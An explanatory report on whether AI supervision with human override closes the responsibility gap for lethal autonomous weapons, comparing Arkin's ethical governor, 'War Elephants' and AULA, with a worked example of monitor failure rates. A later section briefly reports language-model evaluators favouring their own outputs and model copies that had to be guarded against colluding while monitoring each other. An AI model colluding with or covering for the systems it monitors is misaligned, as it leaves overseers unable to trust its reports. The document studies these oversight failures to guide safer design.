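# Accountability for Lethal Autonomous Weapons: Can AI Supervision with Human Override Close the Responsibility Gap?

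## What autonomous weapons, AI supervision and the responsibility gap are

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. When such a weapon kills people whom the law protects, it may be unclear who answers for the deaths, since nobody picked those people as targets. Philosophers and lawyers use the term "responsibility gap" for a wrongful harm for which nobody can fairly or lawfully be held responsible. One proposed remedy is to have a second AI system monitor the weapon and to give a human the power to stop the weapon.

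Suppose a state at war launches an armed drone over a district behind the front line. The commander who orders the launch sets a search zone, a time limit and a description of what to attack, which is enemy supply trucks. From then on, the drone finds its own targets. A supervisory AI, separate from the drone's targeting software, checks each planned action and can warn a human operator, block an attack or withdraw the drone. The operator watches a screen several hundred kilometres away and can cancel any attack. The drone classifies a truck as military and destroys it. The truck was carrying families out of the district, and nine civilians die.

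Several things could explain why nobody stopped it. The supervisory AI may have detected nothing wrong. Perhaps it sent a warning, but the operator had only four seconds to read it, or the enemy had jammed the link. The commander may have known that refugees used that road. Each explanation suggests that a different person is responsible, except for one or two that suggest no one is.

### Two definitions of the weapon

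The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), which sets American policy on autonomous weapons, defines a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The other common definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the laws of war. Its *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and attack targets without human intervention, where selecting includes searching, detecting, identifying and tracking.

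The drone meets both definitions even though the operator has the power to cancel. The American definition expressly includes weapons that an operator can override. The ICRC counts air defence systems with autonomous modes among existing autonomous weapons, although humans supervise almost all such weapons in real time.

A supervisory AI changes the classification even less. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the directive dropped the word "human" that had preceded "operator" in the 2012 version, but that its new glossary defines an operator as a person. The second AI in the drone case is therefore not an operator, and a drone supervised only by that AI would not count as "operator-supervised". In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. No new text appears to be public, so this report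 uses the 2023 definitions.

The two definitions differ on what a human must have chosen beforehand. The Department of Defense classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if its users intend it to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks rather than a model of tank. The ICRC's definition focuses on what the user knows. The user of an ordinary weapon chooses the specific target, time and place at launch, while the user of an autonomous weapon does not know any of these exactly, because the weapon fires when something in its surroundings matches a general target profile.

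Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. Under the American definition, it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt them one by one and still count as semi-autonomous. Under the ICRC's approach, the swarm seems more clearly autonomous, because the commander no longer knows which tank it will hit, or where.

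The definitions also differ in scope. The Department of Defense directive excludes mines and cyber capabilities but covers non-lethal force. The ICRC's definition has no such exclusions, and the ICRC stresses that a very simple device can be highly autonomous in its targeting. It cites a Stockholm International Peace Research Institute count of 154 weapon systems with some autonomy in targeting, 49 of which met the ICRC's definition. Most weapons of this kind protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. In 2019 the ICRC knew of none in use that attacked people directly without human authorisation. Some analysts have since said that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone did so in Libya, but its manufacturer disputes this.

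Under either definition, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on the rules for its use as well as its hardware. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American firm Anduril. It can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the firm's chief executive, an operator must make the final call on each target. The same drone would be autonomous if its owner dropped that rule. In the drone case, the state has chosen to let the drone fire without human approval.

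### In, on and out of the loop

A second set of terms describes the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks unless a person watching it vetoes the attack, and the drone's operator has this role. With humans out of the loop, nobody is involved once the weapon is active.

Writers match these terms to the official categories in different ways. Just Security pairs "in the loop" roughly with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised autonomous ones. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, equates "on the loop" with semi-autonomous. Just Security's pairing fits the American glossary better, because a weapon whose operator can only veto still selects its own targets. But I think *Warfare* is right that being on the loop and being out of it differ by degree.

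A commander can switch off a sentry gun, but the gun reacts so much faster than any person that it may fire before anyone can use the switch. Similarly, if an enemy jams a drone's communications link, the operator can no longer supervise or override the drone, even though nobody chose to remove human control.

Official American usage is also inconsistent. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, before the 2023 revision, pointed out that "human in the loop" had never appeared in the department's policy. The directive's standard is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". The phrase "human in the loop" has since entered targeting doctrine. An April 2026 revision, reviewed by Bloomberg for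 an article that NDTV ran as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, uses it to describe current practice and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which is the drone operator's position. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

According to the ICRC, to supervise a weapon effectively from on the loop, an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene, and a mechanism, such as a communication link, for taking back control or deactivating the system. Human override is the power to stop or cancel what the weapon is about to do, while human takeover means that a person assumes direct control of it. To override a drone, its operator has to notice in time that something is wrong. Takeover also requires the operator to know where the drone is and what it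 is tracking, and to have a link good enough to steer by.

An operator who takes over the drone and fires has chosen the target, whereas one who could have overridden it and did nothing has at most failed to prevent an attack that the drone began. The Department of Defense's definition of an operator-supervised weapon requires only that operators be able to "intervene and terminate engagements", not that they be able to take over.

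A failsafe is a fixed rule that makes the weapon disengage under set conditions, such as a lost link. It works with nobody watching, and the human judgement behind it comes before launch.

### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict. Its main treaties include the 1949 Geneva Conventions and their Additional Protocol I of 1977. Three IHL rules apply to the attack on the truck. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, sets them out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

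Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and forbids attacks in which they cannot reliably do so. Sending the drone onto a road where its sensors cannot tell army trucks from other trucks would break this rule. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. This rule could matter if the truck had been carrying ammunition with civilians close by. Precautions require constant effort to reduce the risk to civilians, for instance by verifying targets and choosing less harmful means where feasible. Attackers must also call off an attack when circumstances change, which is the duty that override most obviously serves.

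Not every civilian death is a breach. Proportionality depends on the harm the attacker expected, so a strike can kill civilians and still be lawful. An honest mistake after proper checks may also be lawful. If the attack on the truck was lawful, there may be no breach for anyone to answer for, even though the families have suffered a terrible loss.

The rules assume that a person makes these judgements. The drone's commander cannot judge this particular truck at launch, because the drone has not found it yet. The commander can only decide in general terms which roads, hours and kinds of vehicle are acceptable. Supervision offers another chance to judge, when the actual truck is on the screen, but how useful that is depends on whether the operator can use the chance.

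### Four things called responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for the nine deaths may be asking what caused them. The drone's software and the commander's order both did, and so did the supervisory AI if it could have blocked the attack and did not. Machines can be responsible in this sense just as people can. A faulty brake, for example, can be responsible for a crash.

Moral blame requires more, since a person deserves it only if they knew or should have known what might happen and could have acted otherwise. The philosophical dispute is mainly about whether anyone in a case like this meets that test. *Warfare* briefly gives both sides: the human who decided to use the weapon is a better candidate for blame than a tool, but blaming that person can seem unfair when the weapon did something unpredictable.

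Criminal guilt also attaches to individuals, but a court has to find it under the definition of a crime. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, requires both a prohibited act and a guilty mind. In his Lieber Institute article, Mako gives two views of command responsibility, a commander's criminal liability for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. He writes that it fails for autonomous weapons because it was designed for human hierarchies, but later presents it as a key way to hold commanders to account when they deploy weapons with serious defects that they knew about or should have foreseen.

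A state must make reparation when conduct legally attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, even if no individual is found guilty. Mako doubts that attribution is easy when a weapon acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. He also notes that victims who sue often face state immunity and classified evidence about how the system worked. As a result, victims may not receive the reparation a state owes them.

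A remedy for one of these can leave another untouched. Suppose the supervisory AI keeps a complete log, which shows that the drone misidentified the truck and that a warning appeared on the operator's screen for two seconds. Investigators now know what caused the deaths, but they have not found a guilty mind, and the log may be the operator's best defence. If the state compensates the families, it may meet its duty to repair the harm without anyone facing blame or trial. Convicting the operator would punish someone but might leave the families with nothing, and it would be unjust if two seconds were too few for anyone to act.

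Safety and accountability are likewise separate. A supervisory AI that blocked nine in ten mistaken attacks would save many lives, which may matter more than anything else it does. But blocking those nine would not make anyone answerable for the tenth, and might even weaken the case against an operator by giving them good reason to trust the system.

States have not said clearly which kind of responsibility they mean. The ICRC records that parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons, have agreed that "human responsibility" for decisions on the use of force "must be retained". A government could agree to this and mean a criminal trial, a disciplinary hearing or a payment.

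### What it would take to close the gap

The question is whether a supervisory AI with human override would make the deploying state and the people acting for it answerable under IHL when a weapon like the drone kills unlawfully. The answer can differ for each kind of responsibility.

The causal gap would close if investigators could reconstruct what the drone, the supervisory AI and each person did, and if the records reached someone independent enough to use them. Closing the gap in moral blame would require at least one person who had enough knowledge and power, at launch or during the flight, to be blamed fairly, not just an operator named on a duty roster.

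A gap in criminal responsibility exists if people escape conviction because the weapon was autonomous, when the law would have convicted them for equally culpable conduct with an ordinary weapon. An accident that ends without a conviction does not by itself show a gap, since most accidents with ordinary weapons also end that way, and rightly so where nobody committed a crime. Supervision would close the gap if it meant that someone's acts or omissions, together with what they knew, met the definition of a crime.

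A state is responsible for an unlawful attack only if the law treats the attack as the state's own conduct, and the state must then make reparation. An override might add little to that responsibility if the state already answers for a weapon that its armed forces chose to launch. But it could determine whether the operator is responsible, since the operator's position exists only because of the override.

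## Design proposals for AI supervisors with human takeover

Engineers proposed machine supervision for autonomous weapons well before the current generation of AI. In the late 2000s Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and his students designed an "ethical governor", a separate program that sits between the software that decides to fire and the hardware that fires, and can block the shot. Newer proposals add learning systems or legal records. The human's job varies widely among them, from cancelling a single attack to choosing which AI model controls the weapon.

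### The ethical governor

The governor uses two lists of rules, prohibitions and obligations. Prohibitions, such as the ban on attacking hospitals, come mostly from the laws of war. Obligations come from the mission's rules of engagement and specify which targets the weapon must attack. When the weapon's software proposes an attack, the governor first checks the prohibitions and blocks the attack if any applies. If none does, it still blocks the attack unless an obligation requires it, so legal permission alone is not enough.

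*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) links accountability to the need for an obligation. If the weapon can fire only when an obligation requires it, somebody must have written that obligation and somebody must have accepted it before launch. A companion program, the "responsibility advisor", displays every obligation in plain language and has the operator tick each one. The operator then types their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

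They tried this program in two scenarios, with an experimenter playing a naive user. One copied a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb Taliban fighters gathered at a funeral. The program displayed the right rules both times. This shows that the software worked, but they were still studying whether reading the rules makes operators follow them better.

Arkin and colleagues' design makes it much easier to cancel an attack than to force one through. A single operator can immediately cancel an attack that the governor has allowed, without giving reasons. Forcing through an attack that the governor has blocked takes two people, ideally the operator and their immediate superior, who must each send a separate code. The program first shows them the rules they are about to break, and then notifies military lawyers and international authorities. In Arkin and colleagues' view, people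 who do this turn the weapon into an extension of the soldier and must accept all responsibility for what it does. They suggest that it may be wiser to leave out the power to force an attack through, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

In the drone case, the governor would probably have let the attack go ahead. It relies mainly on the weapon's sensors and recognition software, which reported an enemy supply truck inside the search zone. The governor can stop an attack on a correctly identified target in the wrong place, such as fighters in a cemetery. It can also reassess a target using intelligence from a military network, so it might have blocked the attack if the network had reported refugees in the truck.

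Arkin's group left machine learning out of the governor to keep it predictable, and allowed its rules to change only between missions, after telling the operator. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, considered this a weakness. He argued that the governor could not learn from experience and might block many lawful attacks, because war produces more situations than any list of rules covers. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Department of Defense would use the design. He told Robohub that his group had also adapted the idea for health care.

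### "War Elephants": human operators and AI proxies

In *War Elephants*, Feldman, Dant and Dreany (2024) accept the unpredictability that Arkin's group tried to eliminate by design. Feldman and Dant work for the American contractor ASRC Federal and Dreany for the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, though the views are their own. They assume that neural networks will control many weapons and will sometimes fail in situations unlike their training. Ancient armies had a similar problem with elephants, which could panic when they met something new. One solution was to divide the work between a driver, called a mahout, who managed the animal, and soldiers on its back, who fought.

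In the modern version, soldiers plan the mission and supervise the weapons, while specialists called AI Operators manage the AI. The Operators work remotely and watch displays of the networks' internal activity. A network that is working well should react in complex ways, neither too simple nor chaotic, and an Operator can learn to notice when it stops doing so.

The Operators also have AI proxies, which sit close to the weapons. During simulations and live training, a proxy observes the human Operators and learns to reproduce their decisions, much as a self-driving system can learn by watching a human driver. While the communications link works, the proxy stays in the background and can alert the humans when a weapon seems to be departing from the rules of engagement.

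If a model performs poorly, the Operators can switch the weapon to another one. Ideally, several models with different designs or training data run at the same time so that Operators can compare them. Operators can also turn the AI off or fall back on conventional rule-based software.

Choosing a model can be a much clearer human decision than missing a chance to veto. Feldman and colleagues suggest that some models might avoid contact with the enemy, while others might have "unrestricted targeting" for very special conditions. An officer who switched on an unrestricted model above a road full of refugees would have had time to think, and investigators could ask what the officer knew. Feldman and colleagues want such changes to stay under direct human control, probably with a time limit. Elsewhere, though, they have both human Operators and proxies monitor and switch models, which means a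 proxy could make the switch without any human having chosen it.

Further safeguards deal with larger failures. If the same anomaly appears across a significant portion of the models, the weapon must disengage immediately. If the link fails, the proxy takes over supervision and continues the mission in the pattern it learned from the humans. Because the proxy can also drift from its task, a failsafe written in conventional software backs it up. The failsafe takes effect when the AI's behaviour, or its time without human supervision, meets criteria that people set in advance. It may then withdraw the weapon, for instance when the available information is ambiguous or contradictory.

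These safeguards could all miss the mislabeled truck. One drone confidently mislabeling one truck is not an anomaly across many models. The drone's information does not appear contradictory, and the mistake takes seconds, so no timer runs out. An Operator watching the network's internal activity might also see nothing odd. The best hope would be a second model, trained on different data, that labels the truck differently.

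The paper reports no trial of these ideas. It also gives no figures for how widespread an anomaly must be, or how long a weapon may go unsupervised, before the weapon disengages.

Feldman and colleagues argue against the arrangement in which a human "sits on the loop, waiting to take over if the AI behaves incorrectly". Their example is one soldier overseeing three weapons that all run the same model. In a fast fight, the soldier may have too much to follow, and an enemy who finds a way to fool one weapon can fool all three. They prefer people and AI to work together closely throughout the mission. The drone case, in which an operator watches a screen and can cancel, is much closer to the arrangement they reject.

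### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA) is mainly a system for establishing in advance who authorises an AI system to do what, and then recording it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose it in *Law at the Speed of AI* for AI agents of every kind, from purchasing software to weapons. Most of the group work for a company that has applied for patents on AULA.

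A defence force would first register each weapon, which links it to the force as the legally responsible body. Australian defence policy already requires an identifiable "Accountable Officer" for each function that uses AI. The registration would include that officer's name and the limits of the weapon's delegated authority.

A planner then writes the mission plan in the usual military format and pairs its paragraphs with rules that a machine can apply. Each rule gives a condition, the act it permits or forbids, and any notice the system must send. In the drone case, a paragraph might restrict attacks to one road between 2 and 5 a.m., and the matching rule would contain the coordinates and times. The officer who approves the plan is recorded as having set the weapon's limits. The plan is thus a kind of advance control directive, in which people decide before launch what the weapon may do.

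Before the weapon acts, a component called the legal interlock compares the proposed act with these rules. It can allow the act, deny it, escalate it to a named commander, or forward the decision to a central system that holds information the weapon lacks. The commander receives an exact description of an escalated attack, and approval covers only that act. For some classes of attack, the plan can require separate approval from a commander and a legal officer. Dedicated hardware inside the weapon enforces denials. The system stores each verdict with the version of the rules it applied and a digital fingerprint of the input data.

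Such a record would help answer the causal question in the truck case. Investigators could find out who approved the plan, which rules the drone carried, and whether any commander received a request to approve the attack. But according to the drone's data, the truck was on the right road at the right hour and belonged to the right category, so the interlock would have allowed the attack and recorded it in full. AULA can also verify the source of sensor data and check that nobody has altered them, but genuine footage can still lead to a wrong label.

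Blycha and colleagues accept much of this. They leave judgements of distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and they write that a weapon under AULA would still need the legal weapons review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires. Their worked example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they reserve lethal autonomous weapons for a later paper. They are also running a simulation that compares the harm AI agents cause under AULA and under existing controls, but they have not yet published results.

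### Monitors in civilian systems

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) discusses AI in critical infrastructure such as power grids, where civilian engineers also have to supervise fast machines. It draws on two international standards documents from 2024. ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers conventional safety functions placed around equipment that an AI controls, which is close to the idea behind Feldman's failsafe. ISO/IEC TS 8200 covers whether people can observe an AI system and take control of it, how the system reacts to uncertainty, and how to verify all this.

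Sharma and Pursiainen would allow full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing the load on a grid within milliseconds, provided that other safeguards exist. Where a mistake could cause major harm, they want a human to approve the action before it happens. They do not write about weapons, but their grid example resembles defence against incoming missiles more than it does an attack on a truck on a road, which usually leaves time for human approval. A state that used these criteria would find it hard to explain why nobody had to approve an attack on the truck.

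Blycha and colleagues describe a safety platform for software agents that the chip company NVIDIA launched in September 2026, with a monitor that runs on separate hardware. NVIDIA claims that the monitor can isolate an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to leave its permitted environment. Leaving the environment is a well-defined event, but software has no similarly simple test for whether a truck carries ammunition or refugees.

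### A thousand attack decisions

Suppose a group of drones decides to make 1,000 attacks, 20 of which would be unlawful. A supervisory AI flags 18 of the unlawful attacks and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 lawful ones. An operator reviews every flagged attack and stops 70% of the unlawful ones. Any attack the operator doesn't stop goes ahead. These numbers are invented, and a real operator's success rate would depend partly on reaction time.

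On average, the operator stops 12.6 unlawful attacks and lets 5.4 pass. Another 2 never reach the operator because the supervisor misses them. In total, 7.4 unlawful attacks go ahead, compared with 20 if nobody supervised the drones. In general, if the supervisor flags a share $d$ of $U$ unlawful attacks and the operator stops a share $h$ of the flagged attacks, then $U(1-dh)$ go ahead. Here that is $20 \times (1 - 0.9 \times 0.7) = 7.4$.

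Now suppose the supervisor shares the weapon's blind spots and flags only 10 of the 20. The operator is as good as before and stops 7 of those 10.

| | Unlawful attacks flagged | Operator stops | Operator lets pass | No human sees | Unlawful attacks that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervision | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Supervisor flags 18 of 20 | 18 | 12.6 | 5.4 | 2 | 7.4 |
| Supervisor shares blind spots | 10 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 13 |

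Whether a human saw an attack matters a great deal for accountability. An operator who lets a flagged attack pass had a warning and the power to act on it, and investigators can ask how long the warning lasted and what it showed. The operator may have a good explanation, since 49 of the 67 warnings in the first run were false. Someone used to that many false warnings will probably take the next one less seriously.

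When the supervisor misses an unlawful attack, the operator gets no warning and so can't have ignored one. With the better supervisor, an operator sees a warning for 73% of the unlawful attacks that go ahead. With the supervisor that shares the weapon's blind spots, the figure is 23%. More civilians die under this second supervisor, and fewer of their deaths can be traced to an operator's decision.

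The comparison could also mislead an investigator who counted only operators' mistakes. Operators let 5.4 unlawful attacks pass in the first run and only 3 in the second, so the second system would look safer. Training the operators would not solve the problem either, because 10 unlawful attacks would remain in the second run even if operators made no mistakes.

### When the weapon and the supervisor make the same mistake

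A supervisor could miss half of the weapon's errors even if it performs well overall. This can happen if both systems learned from the same images or use the same camera. Both may then misidentify civilian trucks that look military from above. A supervisor that recognises 90% of all civilian trucks may do much worse on those the weapon has already misidentified, which are the ones it needs to catch.

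Blycha and colleagues explain that if layered safeguards fail independently, the chance that an unlawful act gets past all of them is the product of the chances that it gets past each one. Two checks that each miss 10% of unlawful attacks would together miss 1% if their failures were independent, but 10% if they always missed the same attacks.

Some evidence suggests that AI overseers share weaknesses with the systems they oversee. Blycha and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models acting as evaluators recognised their own outputs and scored them higher than those of other models. They also cite work in which one copy of a model monitored another, and researchers had to take measures against collusion between the copies. This evidence from language models makes shared errors between a weapon and its supervisor plausible, but it does not show how common such errors would be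 in target recognition.

Arkin's governor is exposed to this problem because it relies heavily on the weapon's own perception. It can catch a mistake about the rules, but if the weapon misidentifies a target, the governor will too unless outside intelligence corrects the error. Using several models trained on different data, as in "War Elephants", should help more. AULA spreads its safeguards across different mechanisms and organisations, and can require a supervisory model to differ from the one it supervises.

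Another risk is that a proxy may learn bad habits from the human Operators it is supposed to replace. If tired Operators have got used to dismissing warnings, a proxy that copies them may do the same.

### When no human can be reached

Jamming is common in current wars, so designers have to decide what happens to a flagged attack when no operator can respond. In the first run of the example, if flagged attacks go ahead unless someone stops them, all 20 unlawful attacks now take place and the supervisor only records them. If an unanswered flag blocks the attack, the only unlawful attacks that go ahead are the 2 that the supervisor missed, but 49 lawful attacks are blocked too.

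That is fewer than the 7.4 unlawful attacks that went ahead with an operator present. In this example, the operator makes civilians less safe than a supervisor that blocks whatever it flags. The operator can, however, let lawful attacks go ahead after a false alarm, and a commander may badly need some of those attacks, for instance to protect soldiers under fire. But this is a military reason for having the human there, and it supports Arkin and colleagues' suggestion that operators should perhaps be able to cancel an attack but not to force one through.

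If the communication link is lost, Arkin's governor can keep checking its rules because it is part of the weapon, but the operator can no longer cancel the attack. In "War Elephants", the proxy guides the weapon through the rest of the mission until a failsafe intervenes. Feldman and colleagues describe the result as "a semblance of human oversight". That description is fair because, although the proxy may follow patterns it learned from people, those people have not seen the current target.

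Under AULA, the weapon keeps applying the rules it received before launch, and its authority ends when it reaches the limits on area, time or type of target. An attack that needs a commander's approval presumably cannot go ahead. A learning component may also apply what it has learned from a commander's earlier decisions, but it can only restrict the weapon further or ask for human approval. This is a much safer role for a learning system than that of Feldman's proxy, because a mistake by the component can at worst leave the weapon with the authority it already had.

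Even so, an order to stop cannot reach the weapon until the link returns. Suppose the plan allows attacks until 5 a.m., and the commander learns at 3:10 that refugees are using the road. The commander can cancel the plan at once, but a drone without a link may keep attacking trucks for almost two hours. A shorter time limit would reduce the danger, and the officer who approved the plan chose the limit. Human takeover would not help, because it needs a better link than cancelling does.

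### Who answers for the supervisor's own error

Arkin and colleagues assign responsibility to whoever authorises the mission, whoever overrides the governor, and the people who write its rules or translate them into code. This works well if the mistake is in the rules. If a programmer left hospitals out of the prohibitions and the weapon then attacked one, investigators could trace the error to that programmer. But the scheme covers only people who act, so it leaves out an operator who fails to cancel an attack. It is also less helpful if the rules were sound but the weapon misidentified its target, because the error then began in the recognition software.

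"War Elephants" holds the Operator accountable for the "effectiveness and proportionality" of the models in use. If no suitable model exists, the Operator or the proxy must deactivate the weapon's AI. Proportionality is an awkward standard for a model because the law applies it to attacks. A model with an excellent record can still carry out an attack that a reasonable commander would have known was excessive. It is also hard to see how the Operator could fairly answer for a proxy's failure to deactivate the AI while the link was down, though the Operator could answer for training the proxy badly or agreeing to rely on it.

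Feldman and colleagues mention an older legal rule, scienter, that may fit better. It makes the owner or handler of an animal known to be dangerous legally responsible if the animal injures someone. By analogy, a military that keeps a weapon it knows to be unpredictable would pay for the harm, without anyone having to show which handler made the mistake. That could get compensation to the families of the nine people in the truck, but it would not show that anyone deserved punishment.

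Blycha and colleagues connect each approval with a named person. They argue that even an unconsidered approval counts against the person who gave it, as it would for anyone who signs a document without reading it. They acknowledge that AULA cannot guarantee the quality of a review, and that large numbers of requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex. The plan can therefore cap the number of requests, and if there are too many, the system narrows the weapon's authority or requires a second approver.

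Comparing the operator to someone who signs a contract unread is a little harsh, because the signer could usually have read it, while the operator has four seconds and a screen full of false alarms. There is also a danger that whoever pressed the button last will be blamed because that name is the easiest to find in the record of the attack, while the people who bought an AI supervisor with so many false alarms don't appear in it.

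When a supervisor misses an attack entirely, the people who tested it and the commander who relied on it probably knew more than the operator did. If tests had shown the supervisor missing half of the weapon's mistakes, and the commander had read the results before sending the drone over a road that refugees used, the commander would bear much of the blame. If the developer had hidden the results, much of that blame would move to the developer. If nobody had tested the supervisor on the weapon's mistakes, nobody would have known about the blind spots the two systems shared, and any blame would depend on who should have ordered the test.

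## The philosophical argument about who is responsible

The claim that autonomous weapons leave nobody to blame comes mainly from two philosophers, Andreas Matthias and Robert Sparrow. They wrote long before current AI and didn't discuss weapons with an AI supervisor, but both considered having a human watch the machine and gave reasons to doubt that this would solve the problem.

### Matthias on machines that learn

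Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, wrote mostly about civilian machines such as lifts and diagnostic programs. His argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives on the basis of those facts.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes the rules it acts on, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
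3. For some of what such a machine does, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.
4. Society will not give these machines up, so it must find some way to deal with the gap or else blame people unjustly.

The operating manual for an ordinary machine determines what its owner and its maker are each responsible for. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the owner is at fault, and if it explodes, the maker is. Responsibility is harder to divide this way when a machine learns. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The lift isn't defective in the usual sense, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors to improve. Its maker may be able to prove that waiting times will fall overall, but Matthias thinks we cannot determine from such statistics who is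 responsible for a particular failure.

Many weapons that use machine learning don't have to learn this way. A military can train the drone's recognition software, freeze it and test it before launch. In a recent reply to the gap argument, the philosopher Seumas Miller notes that unpredictability may be low if a weapon cannot update itself during a mission (Miller 2025). But freezing the software doesn't remove the problem. As Matthias points out, people can learn what a neural network will do only by testing it, and no set of tests covers every truck on every road.

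### Sparrow on "killer robots"

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft controlled by AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. There is no targeting error. The machine has its reasons, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asks whom to put on trial. His argument runs roughly as follows:

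1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if it is typically impossible to hold anyone justly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer of the weapon's limits. In any case, the more autonomous the weapon is, the less they can predict or control its choices.
3. The commander is not responsible, because the commander's orders do not determine which targets the weapon chooses.
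4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment make sense, and punishment makes no sense for something that cannot suffer.
5. There is no other candidate.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons in war.

The first premise rests on respect for the people killed. Sparrow argues that if nobody can answer for the decision to kill them, we treat them "like vermin". Their relatives are also entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that accidents happen in war and that sometimes nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons for which this is the normal result.

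Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle is independent enough that the adult in command doesn't control each shot, but not mature enough to deserve punishment for it. He expects military robots to be in a similar position for the foreseeable future. If an army declared the commander responsible anyway, it would risk punishing someone for something they could not control. Using the weapon is therefore unfair either to its victims or to the commander.

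The argument may not cover the drone that destroyed the refugees' truck. Its mistake looks more like a stray shell than a decision to murder prisoners. Sparrow says existing autonomous weapons resemble long-range artillery, where whoever orders the shot accepts the risk that it will land in the wrong place. But he thinks the comparison fits less well as weapons become more autonomous. Armies buy smart weapons because they expect them to choose targets well, so it would be odd to treat those choices as mere inaccuracy.

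### Whether the commander accepted the risk

Most critics attack the claim that the commander is not responsible. Himmelreich (2019) argues that superiors can be responsible because they are in command, and that the claim wrongly assumes commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. The drone's commander could not pick out this truck, but did decide whether to put a drone above the road, at what hours and for how long.

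Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use the comparison with child soldiers against Sparrow. Joseph Kony, who led the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children and armed them. Their immaturity does not reduce his responsibility for the people they killed. Simpson and Müller argue that giving a weapon to someone not competent to use it is negligent, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the car keys and stay at home, and that the negligent person is responsible for what follows. Miller similarly holds politicians and commanders responsible if they knew, or should have known, that a weapon was unpredictable and deployed it anyway.

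This reply is very convincing if the commander knew that refugees used the road. It is less convincing if the commander had read good test results, chosen a road that intelligence reported to be free of civilians and set a short time limit. That commander also accepted a risk, but a reasonable one, and we don't usually blame people when a reasonable risk turns out badly. Philosophers use the term tracing for blaming someone for a later event because of an earlier choice, and it requires that there was something wrong with the earlier choice. Sparrow's claim about commanders is therefore false of careless launches, but it may be true of careful ones.

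### Sharing responsibility or accepting it in advance

Sparrow considers the candidates for responsibility one at a time. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that responsibility belongs to the military chain of command, in which many people contribute to what a weapon does.

Miller explains how people can share responsibility. In his account, people act jointly if each does their part believing that together they will achieve a shared end. His example is a drone strike without autonomous weapons. A soldier reports a man digging, analysts study the drone's video and conclude that he is planting a bomb, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Each is responsible for their own part and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. The shares need not be equal, and Miller would punish commanders more severely than their subordinates if such an attack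 went badly wrong.

A machine can't be a member of such a group, because in Miller's view it has no intentions and can't recognise moral reasons. This is a problem in the truck case, where software did the analysts' work. The people involved with the drone may share responsibility for sending it, but none of them judged that this truck was military.

Miller's remedy is to redesign people's jobs. An institution can create a post with a clear duty, and whoever accepts the post and neglects the duty is responsible for the neglect. For example, an army could appoint an officer to test whether the supervisory AI catches the drone's own mistakes, and forbid launches until that officer has signed the results. If nobody ran the test, it would be clear that the officer should have. This would close some responsibility gaps, but it would not help if everyone did their job properly and the drone still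 killed nine people, because nobody would be at fault even when everyone's part was considered together.

Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that the holder of a prestigious office agree in advance to take responsibility for an autonomous weapon, even if only that agreement links them to what it does. Arkin's program, which has the operator type their name before a mission, is a modest version of this idea.

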